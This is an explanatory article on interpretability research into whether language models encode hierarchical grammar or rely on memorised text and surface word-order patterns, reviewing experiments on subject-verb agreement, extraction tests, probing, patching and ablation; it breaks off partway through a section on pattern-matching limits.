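# Whether hierarchical abstraction in language models can be separated from verbatim memorisation and superficial pattern matching

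## Hierarchy, memorisation and pattern matching, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Nobody programs rules of grammar into it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over billions or trillions of words until its predictions improve, and the finished model writes sentences that are nearly always grammatical. It may do this by applying rules over phrases and clauses, of the kind linguists describe, by reproducing stored text, or by following regularities in word order that usually give the same answer as the rules. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and one long-running question in the field is whether those computations can be used to tell these possibilities apart.

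Much of the work uses subject-verb agreement in English. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used an example that has since become standard: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is right next to the verb.

### Hierarchy in grammar and in meaning

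Sentences are hierarchical in that phrases sit inside other phrases. The noun phrase "the cabinet" is part of the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which is part of the larger noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet". The head of a noun phrase is the noun that determines whether the whole phrase is singular or plural, and here it is "keys". English agreement is a hierarchical rule because the verb matches the head of the subject phrase, however many words separate them. The verb is therefore still plural after "the keys to the cabinet in the hall behind the kitchen". A linear rule uses only the position or order of words, such as "agree with the first noun" or "agree with the nearest noun".

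Meaning also has a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so whatever is true of all mammals is true of dogs, and of any mammal that no one has yet described. A model that represents these categories could draw that inference about an unfamiliar species. A model that had learned only how often "dog" and "animal" appear together would do well on questions about dogs but could not extend the inference to the new species.

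### Three routes to "are"

Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". It could have identified "keys" as the head of the subject phrase and matched the verb to it. It could be reproducing the passage from its training data, which is quite possible because the example appears in many linguistics papers. Or it could be using a statistic about word sequences, such as that "are" tends to follow when the first noun in a sentence is plural.

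The verb has only two forms, so the three routes cannot all give different answers to a single prompt, but a few prompts together can distinguish them.

| Prompt | Head of the subject | First noun | Nearest noun | Recall of "the keys to the cabinet are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is | are |
| The man with the keys to the cabinet | is | is | is | are |
| Beside the cabinet, the keys to the drawer | are | is | is | no passage to recall |

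A model that answers "are", "is", "are" has behaved as the head rule requires, and none of the other columns fits it. But the linear rule "agree with the first noun that does not follow a preposition" also gets all three prompts right, without referring to phrases inside phrases. That rule fails on "The cabinet's keys", but a sceptic could amend it to handle that case too. Some sufficiently complicated linear rule will fit any finite list of prompts, which is one reason to look at the model's internals as well as its answers.

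Pattern matching, defined loosely for now, means answering by a surface regularity, such as a frequent word sequence, a sentence template, or a tendency for the verb to agree with the first noun. Unlike recall, it works on sentences that were not in the training data, but it fails where the hierarchical rule would succeed, when the regularity and the sentence's structure give different answers.

### How to test for recall

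The standard test for verbatim memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines this test precisely. Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is given *p* and picks the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

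Studies differ in the lengths of prompt and continuation they use. Carlini and colleagues required an exact continuation of 50 tokens, about 25 words, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a 50-token prefix with a 50-token continuation as the common setting. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation. Prompt length has a large effect on how much text is extracted. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of sequences from a model with 6 billion weights with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. A failed test with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the passage.

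A successful test can also mislead, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from entries that postdate its training. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate calculated from the later passages was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match far better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

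Even long matches can include text that a model did not need to memorise. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, examined passages that a model continued exactly for 32 tokens and found many that it could have worked out from the prefix, such as lines of code that count upwards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this more directly by removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data and training a new model, which still completed a significant fraction of them. Cooper and colleagues respond to results of this general kind by pointing out that near-copies can remain in the data after the exact copies are removed.

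In the cabinet sentence, "are" is a single token and one of only two serious candidates, so no prefix-continuation test could establish that a model recalled it. Researchers who want to rule out recall have to use sentences that cannot have been in the training data.

### Why correct answers on ordinary text settle little

Linzen and colleagues showed that ordinary text is an easy test of subject-verb agreement. They used an LSTM, an older kind of network than today's language models, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They gathered about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, used a tenth of them for training and validation, and trained the network to predict from the preceding words whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time. A second network, which saw only the common nouns in order, could hardly have learned any grammar,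 yet it was wrong only 4.2% of the time. Most verbs are close to their subjects, with no other noun in between, and in those cases the head rule and the crudest linear rule give the same answer.

The networks performed differently on sentences with an agreement attractor, a noun such as "cabinet" that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network made errors in about 6% of cases and the nouns-only network in 46%. A network trained only to predict the next word, as a language model is, did much worse, with errors in 6.78% of cases overall and below-chance performance on the hardest sentences. A large Google language model, with over a billion weights, still failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network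 this kind of grammar.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained better LSTMs on next-word prediction in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and used a stricter test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because it has learned that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To remove such clues, they took sentences from annotated corpora and replaced each content word with a random one that had the same grammatical features. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentences were grammatical nonsense that no one had written before, so a model could not rely on word meanings or recite a memorised sentence.

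Accuracy in Italian fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the meaningless ones, and in English from 81.0% to 74.1%. A model that counted five-word sequences scored 43.4% on the meaningless English sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks were clearly doing something that counting short word sequences cannot do. The English average, however, rests on only 41 original sentences and combines two constructions with opposite results. When a clause came between subject and verb, the construction closest to the cabinet example, accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 68.7% on the meaningless sentences, so the networks had been relying a fair amount on familiar vocabulary there. When one subject had two verbs, as in the shuttle sentence, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues suspected that ambiguity in the original sentences had lowered the 67.5%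 figure.

Testing with meaningless sentences also doesn't rule out linear rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports the objection that these networks might copy the grammatical number of the first noun in the sentence to all the verbs, which they could do even with random vocabulary.

Averages over many sentences can conceal such rules even when the test set contains the right items. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied small models of the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They scored each type of sentence separately and found changes that showed up little in the overall average. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject. Then they became sensitive to the word just before the verb.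 When that word was a plural noun, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects and fell for singular ones. All the sentence types improved together only later in training.

Researchers call inputs in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they differ from it in a way that matters to the test. Two rules can give the same outputs on in-distribution inputs but different outputs on out-of-distribution ones, so researchers can tell which rule a model follows only by testing it on out-of-distribution inputs.

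Nonce words, which are invented words with no meaning, are the extreme case of unfamiliar vocabulary. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added two to models that accept images as well as text. The captions for the two words were identical, and the spelling didn't mark either word as plural because the model processed each one as a single symbol. Only the pictures differed, showing one imaginary creature for the singular word and several for the plural. The researchers trained only the two new vocabulary entries and froze the rest of the model. The models then chose the right verb more often than chance, even with three attractors between the subject and the verb, though less reliably than for real nouns. Neither memorised sentences nor counts of which verbs occur with which noun can explain this result, but a rule that matches the verb to the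 first noun can, because every test sentence began with its subject.

### What is inside a transformer, and how to interfere with it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example of "river bank", where attention can bring information from "river" to "bank" and so settle which kind of bank is meant. The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token separately, through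 thousands of small units called neurons. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed afterwards, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

Some part of this machinery has to detect that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase, and raise the probability of the plural verb "are". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the parts that do this in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, 16 layers and eight attention heads in each layer. Their work illustrates the main methods.

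A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at "cabinet" in many such prompts and train a simple classifier to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. Success shows that the information is present at that point, but it can't show that the model uses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in a small Pythia model, some of the features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of syntax in transformers, found that 85% of the studies with probes reported recovering syntactic information, but only 19% of studies intervened in the model, so most of the literature is evidence about what information is present rather than what the model uses.

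Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher replaces an activation during one run of the model with its value from another run. For example, the researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinet" but replace one activation with its value from "The keys to the cabinet". If the preferred verb changes from "is" to "are", that activation carries the number of the subject. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) describes applying this procedure to one attention head at a time to compare agreement across languages. Patching can show that a component is enough to change the answer on the prompts in question, but not how the information got there or what the component would do on a different sort of sentence.

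In ablation, researchers disable a component, often by fixing its activations at their average over many inputs, and check which abilities get worse. This can show that the model needs the component for a task, but not that the component is specific to that task. For example, Yao and colleagues excluded the first layer's MLP block from their analysis because ablating it broadly damaged the model's output.

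They put numbers on both interventions with what they call the agreement gap, *G*: the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence and the probability of the other form. On their test pairs *G* was +3.48, which makes the right verb roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one. Swapping the subject for its singular or plural counterpart turned it into −3.48. The two measures are then

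necessity = (*G* original − *G* ablated) / *G* original

sufficiency = (*G* original − *G* patched) / (*G* original − *G* swapped subject)

Yao and colleagues narrowed the mechanism down to 18 neurons and one attention head in the thirteenth layer by their count. Ablating these reduced the gap to +0.76 (78% necessity), and patching them brought it to −2.29 (83% sufficiency). Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's grammatical number forward, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

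The mechanism is remarkably compact for a network with a billion weights, and it held up on other constructions and on sentences from Wikipedia. However, in the templates that Yao and colleagues wrote, the subject is also the first noun, so a model that merely copied the number of the first noun could have the same 18 neurons and the same head. The experiment traces how the information that "keys" is plural reaches "are", but not how the model selects "keys" as the noun to agree with. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an attempt to defeat positional rules with scrambled prompts such as "There key near the boxes", across models from 124 million to 32 billion weights, but the noun that should control the verb comes first in that prompt too.

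### Three views

One view is that models process hierarchical rules, which apply to nested units, with components that they do not use for rules over word order. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) states this view in its title. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) find that several kinds of agreement depend on overlapping sets of units, which is compatible with this view. A rival view is that surface patterns explain most of what looks like hierarchy, and that models rely on heuristics that grow longer and more elaborate with training. A third group doubts that there is a clean boundary. Merullo and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is a specific fact that a model has stored but can use in any wording, and they place abilities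 along a spectrum from recitation to reasoning.

These views disagree on questions that experiments can test. If a probe recovers a syntax tree from a model's activations, does the model use the tree? When the training data fit a hierarchical rule and a linear rule equally well, as simple English questions do, which rule does the model learn? Could a researcher tell from the model's internals before it receives an input on which the rules differ? Can engineers remove memorised passages from a model without changing its grammar or reasoning? Does a model represent dogs as a kind of mammal and mammals as a kind of animal, or does it only encode that the words occur together?

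## The view that models have separate components for hierarchical structure

If a model has components that it uses only for hierarchical rules, different hierarchical constructions should depend on many of the same components, and rules about word order should depend on others. Disabling the hierarchical components should then make the model worse at hierarchical sentences but leave its handling of word-order rules mostly intact. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller tested these predictions in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, and their experiment is the best evidence for the view.

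They modelled it on a study of the human brain. Musso and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers rules of Italian and Japanese, some real and some that depended only on word position. People judged sentences more accurately under the real rules, and the brain's language areas responded only to those. A transformer has no built-in preference for hierarchy, so any similar division would have to come from its training text. There is some reason to expect such a division. Linguists have long argued that no human language has a rule like "put the negation after the third word", and treating sentences as nested phrases may be the most efficient way for a model to describe its training data.

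### Eighteen small grammars

The experiment used six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights: two Qwen 2 models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote three hierarchical and three linear grammars for each of English, Italian and Japanese, 18 in total. Each grammar has 1,106 pairs of sentences in which one sentence follows the rule and the other breaks it. They drew examples from half of the pairs and used the other half for testing.

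The model sees an instruction, ten example sentences labelled "Yes" or "No" (five of each), and then a new sentence to label. Its answer is whichever of the two words it gives the higher probability. These are the English grammars, with the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative (hierarchical) | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a | 96% |
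| Subordinate clause (hierarchical) | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | (same sentence, but ending in "chapter the") | 98% |
| Passive (hierarchical) | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a | 96% |
| Negation in fifth position (linear) | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't | 81% |
| Reversed word order (linear) | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman | 61% |
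| Question word before the last word (linear) | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? | 62% |

Llama 3.1 70B averaged 97% on the three hierarchical English grammars and 68% on the three linear ones. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, averaged 68% and 63%. Across the six models, the difference between hierarchical and linear scores was statistically significant in English and Italian but not in Japanese, where the largest model scored 99% on two of the three linear grammars.

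Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone is weak evidence about mechanisms, so they looked for the components involved. Judging reversed sentences is an unusual task on unusual text, and a model would probably be less accurate at it even if it used the same components for everything.

### Finding the neurons that affect the answer

In this experiment, a "neuron" is one number in the output of an attention or MLP block, which differs slightly from the neurons inside the MLP block. The aim is to measure how much each neuron contributes to the choice between "Yes" and "No".

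Take a test sentence *t*, "a woman reads a chapter", and its counterpart *t′*, "a woman reads chapter a". The right answer for *t* is "Yes" and for *t′* it is "No". Let *m* be the model's score for the wrong answer to *t* minus its score for the right one, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Activation patching measures the effect of a neuron *z* directly:

effect of *z* = *m*(*t*, with *z* set to its value on *t′*) − *m*(*t*)

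If the effect is large, changing this one neuron pushes the model a good way towards the answer for the other sentence. The trouble is that every neuron needs its own run of the model, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect of *z* ≈ ∂*m*/∂*z* × (*z* on *t′* − *z* on *t*)

The term ∂*m*/∂*z* is the slope of *m* with respect to *z*, or how quickly *m* changes when *z* changes a little. If a neuron has the value 2.0 on *t* and 0.5 on *t′*, and the slope at *t* is −0.4, the estimated effect is −0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = +0.6. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It assumes the slope stays constant between the two values, so it will be wrong where the true relationship curves. But it needs only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the same calculation used to compute slopes during training. Sankaranarayanan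 and colleagues report that the estimates usually correlate almost perfectly with the exact effects, though less well in the first and last layers.

For each grammar, the researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects, then counted how many of these neurons each pair of grammars shared. Pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more neurons than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar (p < 0.001). They also shared more than pairs of linear grammars did, although linear grammars with the same rule in different languages, such as reversed word order, overlapped more than other linear pairs. The appendix gives identical test statistics for English, Italian and Japanese, so it probably reports one pooled test rather than three separate tests.

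### Disabling them

Overlap shows only where the influential neurons are, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested what they do. They combined the top neurons from all the hierarchical grammars into one set and those from all the linear grammars into another. The linear set was about twice as large because the linear grammars shared so few neurons. They trimmed it, layer by layer, to the size of the hierarchical set, keeping the neurons with the strongest effects, and drew a random set of the same size as a control. They then ablated each set by fixing its neurons at their average activations, and repeated the test.

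Ablating the random set did the least damage overall. The table gives p-values for the comparisons between sets. A small p-value means a difference this large would be rare if the two ablations were equally harmful.

| Test sentences | Hierarchical set vs linear set | Hierarchical set vs random set | Linear set vs random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hierarchical | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
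| English, linear | 0.73 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Italian, hierarchical | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Italian, linear | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Japanese, hierarchical | 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Japanese, linear | 0.06 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

As predicted, ablating the hierarchical set harmed performance on hierarchical sentences more than ablating the linear set did in all three languages. The reverse prediction fails for linear sentences. Ablating the linear set did somewhat more harm on average, but the difference is not significant in any language. In English and Japanese, ablating the hierarchical set also harmed performance on linear sentences more than ablating random neurons did, so the models must have been using some of those neurons for both kinds of sentence. In Italian, it did no more harm than ablating random neurons.

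The test may explain part of this. The models were often near 50% on the linear grammars to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the trimming had removed about half of the linear set. Still, the evidence supports a one-way separation, so "disjoint" in the paper's title is too strong.

Some models also lack this separation. Both Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and the larger Qwen model showed the selective pattern in English and Italian. Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model lost accuracy under ablation, but not selectively, and in Japanese the pattern appeared only some of the time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that specialisation grows with model size and the amount of training text. Size alone can't explain the difference, though, because Llama 2 has more than four times as many weights as the larger Qwen model, which was selective. The experiment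 also can't show whether retraining the same model from a different random start would produce the same division of neurons.

### The same grammars with invented words

Hierarchical sentences are ordinary English, while sentences like "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" hardly ever occur in training text. One set of neurons might therefore respond to familiar language and the other to unfamiliar language, regardless of structure. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues addressed this possibility by replacing the vocabulary with nonce words. For example, "a wug ungos the snorfle" follows the declarative rule, and "a wug ungos snorfle the" breaks it.

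The neurons that were influential for hierarchical English overlapped strongly with those for hierarchical nonce sentences. Ablating the English hierarchical set lowered accuracy on hierarchical nonce sentences more than ablating the English linear set (p = 0.004) or random neurons (p < 0.001). If the hierarchical set consisted of neurons for familiar English, ablating it should have had little effect on these sentences. On linear nonce sentences, ablating the English hierarchical and linear sets again lowered accuracy by about the same amount (p = 0.41).

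Accuracy was much lower on the nonce grammars than with real words. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70%, 61% and 89% on the three hierarchical nonce grammars and 70%, 59% and 55% on the linear ones. The gap between the two types was smaller but remained. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that this makes the models somewhat unlike people, whose language areas respond less to such nonsense sentences. They conclude that the models' neurons are sensitive mainly to the structure of the grammar, and only a little to meaning or familiarity.

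### What a check on the last word could explain

That conclusion is open to doubt because of how the experiment produces its ungrammatical sentences. In all the hierarchical grammars, each ungrammatical sentence is the correct sentence with its last two words swapped, so in English it always ends in "a" or "the". A model could label every sentence in the three English hierarchical grammars correctly by answering "No" whenever the last word is an article, which is a linear rule. The linear grammars also have shortcuts. For example, a sentence that breaks the negation rule always ends in "doesn't" or "don't".

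The same problem affects the search for neurons. Because *t* and *t′* differ only in the order of their last two words, attribution patching selects neurons that react to the swap. All the hierarchical grammars use that swap, whereas two of the three English linear grammars move a negation or a question word. The hierarchical grammars would therefore share more neurons with each other than with the linear grammars even if no neuron represented a phrase. The third English linear grammar, reversed word order, would be the most informative comparison because it uses the same swap with the answers reversed, so "woman a" is right and "a woman" is wrong. But the averages that support the main claim combine it with the other linear grammars.

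The nonce sentences don't address this worry because they keep the articles. For example, "A wug ungos snorfle the" still ends in "the". The Japanese results help slightly. In Japanese, the swap leaves a particle stranded after the verb, so a shortcut that detected only English articles would fail, but one that detected small grammatical words at the end of a sentence would still work. A harder test would use pairs such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". Both endings are ordinary English, so a model could not identify the correct sentence from the last two words alone.

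The nonce sentences address the concern about rarity better. They rule out that the hierarchical set responds only to familiar nouns and verbs, or to sentences the model has seen. But they keep the grammatical words in the same arrangement. The frame of "A wug ungos the snorfle" is common in English, while that of "the arcuplos ungo a doesn't blorft" almost never occurs. Neurons that distinguish common frames from rare ones would therefore produce the same results. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they write that asking a model for a grammaticality judgement may make it sensitive to valid language in general, rather than to the particular structures in the prompt. To remove the confound, researchers would have to train a model on text in which positional rules are as common as ordinary grammar.

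Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also have reservations about neurons as a unit of analysis. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so knowing that it is active may reveal little about what the model is computing. The sets of neurons are also unordered lists that could contain one mechanism or twenty, and the experiment doesn't show how the neurons work together or whether they matter outside this judgement task. If they do matter elsewhere, a model that answered without relying on them might be using heuristics, so checking for them could be a way to detect pattern matching from a model's internal activity. But nobody can use this check until experiments show that the neurons track phrases rather than the ends of sentences.

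### Grammar as a separate ability

Other experiments avoid the last-word problem because they test grammar with more varied sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who found that different kinds of agreement share units, also tested ablated models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon has pairs of sentences that differ slightly. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should give it the higher probability. Ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.61% on average across seven models, compared with 1.68% for ablating random units.

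Most of that average drop comes from Gemma (20.91%) and Mistral (12.72%). In the other five models, the drop was between 0.76% and 5.54%. Either grammar in those five is spread over many more units, or other units can take over when the most responsive ones are removed. Neither possibility fits well with the view that every model has a compact grammar component.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper separation. A neuron inside an MLP block first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and then passes it through a function that shrinks most negative values almost to zero. Researchers had often treated those negative values as inactive. Kong and colleagues ranked neurons by how far the distribution of their pre-activations over ordinary text is from a bell curve. They call the furthest ones Wasserstein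 neurons, after the distance measure they used. In three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, they took the top 1% in each layer and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero.

This made the models much worse at predicting text, and a badly damaged model tends to do worse at grammar along with everything else. To control for this, Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative pre-activations of the neurons whose pre-activation distributions were closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until the model predicted text just as poorly. That took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model. The control left grammar largely intact, while doing the same to the 1% of neurons classed as Wasserstein neurons caused large drops on BLiMP and a second grammar benchmark.

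The result was the opposite for other abilities. On eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 11 percentage points under the control and by about 4 when the Wasserstein neurons were affected, with a truthfulness test as the only exception. This is a separation in both directions, which the ablations of hierarchical and linear neurons did not produce.

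This separation, though, is between grammar and other abilities. The extra prediction errors in Llama fell much more on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles than on nouns and main verbs. Kong and colleagues also found that one neuron in Pythia 1.4B gives very different values to words such as "for" and "the", even when its input activations are similar. A model needs to tell prepositions from determiners to find nested phrases, but it would also need to do so to follow the linear rule "agree with the first noun that does not follow a preposition". Neurons like this one could therefore serve either a hierarchical rule or a linear one.

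### Features shared across languages and new words

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, replaced neurons with a unit meant to avoid polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set:

activation = baseline + Σ (strength of feature *i* × direction of feature *i*) + error

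A feature in this sense is a direction in activation space that ideally represents one thing, such as "plural". Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They then trained a probe for each grammatical property in each of 23 languages, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe using a version of attribution patching that is more accurate but needs more compute.

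For a given property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, so the model formed shared features without a balanced mix of languages.

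Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened while the model was translating. Some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on the output. Even so, turning up a single feature often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation, usually without affecting its other properties. For some properties one feature was not enough, and the researchers often had to turn features up well beyond their natural range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

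A plural feature that works in several languages can't be a record of which English words follow each other. Studdiford and Misra reached a similar result with the two nouns that their models had learned from pictures. Before adding these new nouns, they used real nouns to locate the mechanism for number agreement with four methods, including attribution patching. Interventions on that mechanism also shifted the verb after the new nouns. The effect didn't differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from sentences that showed whether they were singular or plural (p = 0.65).

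Studdiford and Misra drew a line from the average position of 500 plural nouns in the model's vocabulary to the average position of their singular forms, and measured how far each new noun moved along it during training. The new singular and plural nouns each moved towards the matching end, and both moved further when the evidence came from pictures. The study tested only two small models from one family, and only in English. Even so, it is hard to see how item-specific knowledge could explain these results, because the researchers located the mechanism before the models had learned anything about the new nouns.

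The shared features and the new nouns are strong evidence that models represent grammatical number as a category. They are weaker evidence that models have separate components for hierarchy. Like the 18 neurons that Yao and colleagues found, they don't show how the model picks out the noun that the verb should agree with.

### How far the wider literature supports the view

The systematic review by Graichen and colleagues helps to check whether these experiments are typical. Besides the high success rate of probing studies, they report that 79% of 140 studies of models' internal mechanisms found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. They also find that models which do well on one grammatical phenomenon tend to do well on the others, and they take this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. Shared grammatical components would produce that pattern, but so would better training overall.

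The percentages need careful interpretation because Graichen and colleagues recorded each study's own conclusions, and the studies define "syntactic knowledge" in different ways. Hardly any of that evidence bears on whether models have separate components for hierarchical rules, since researchers can find syntactic knowledge without comparing hierarchical rules with linear ones. Few of the studies intervened in a model, so most could not have shown that a component was necessary even if they had made that comparison.

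The studies also concentrate on English and on one family of models. English is the only language in 69% of them, and 91% include it. BERT, a model from 2018, accounts for 30% of all the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so it can choose a verb using the words that follow, while current language models can use only the words before it. Results from English may also overstate how well models do in other languages. In data from 76 studies and 113 languages, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with each step down a scale of how much digital material a language has.

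Graichen and colleagues suspect that publication bias has raised the success rates, because researchers publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. They still conclude that transformers encode a good deal of syntax, and only an enormous bias could overturn that conclusion, because thousands of results support it. The claim about separate components is more vulnerable to this bias because it rests on far fewer experiments. A researcher who looked for separate hierarchical and linear neurons but found one mixed set, as happened with Llama 2, would have had more trouble publishing the result.

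## The view that surface patterns explain most of what looks like hierarchy

In the experiment on separate hierarchical and linear neurons, a model could have passed all three English hierarchical tests by labelling a sentence ungrammatical whenever it ended in "a" or "the". Researchers who favour surface explanations expect such shortcuts to be common. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word by any method, and a regularity in the training text is often enough for that, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has learned an abstract rule.

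In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning well beyond grammar, arguing that a language model doing mathematics is best understood as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Few researchers claim that surface patterns explain everything a model does, so the dispute is mostly about how much they explain.

### Matching a model's predictions with word counts

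One way to support the view is to reproduce a model's predictions from counts of word sequences in its training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried this with a model of 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. His rules use up to seven of the preceding tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. The result is a pattern *α*, and the rule's prediction is

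probability of next token *t* = (number of times *α* is followed by *t*) / (number of times *α* is followed by anything)

In one story, the word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb". The closest rule looked for a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play" instead.

The closest rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 78% of the time (79% with a different measure of closeness) across 100 stories the model had not seen. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. But Nguyen chose the closest of several hundred rules separately for each token, after looking at the model's prediction, and with that many rules some will agree by luck. A single rule fixed in advance, using the longest matching sequence of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls his results a description of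 the model's predictions, not an explanation.

The changes during training are more informative. The model's predictions first became more like those of simple rules, then moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer while still getting closer to rules that used six or seven. Michaelov and Arnett found a similar progression for subject-verb agreement.

Nguyen thinks leading models go well beyond rules of this kind, such as when they write a long rhyming poem. He speculates that they might apply similar rules to categories of words instead of individual tokens. That may be right, but a rule over categories is already fairly abstract. The surface view needs a definition that limits in advance what counts as "pattern matching". Otherwise the term can expand to include whatever a model turns out to do, and the view can't be wrong.

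### How far pattern matching can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, provide one. Their idea is that a learner can treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if swapping them never changed the answer in the training data. Suppose that the training data consist of four questions:

| Person | Relation | Question | Answer |
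|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | mother | birthplace | Lisbon |
| Ben | teacher | birthplace | Lisbon |
| Anna | mother | job | nurse |
| Dev | neighbour | favourite colour | green |

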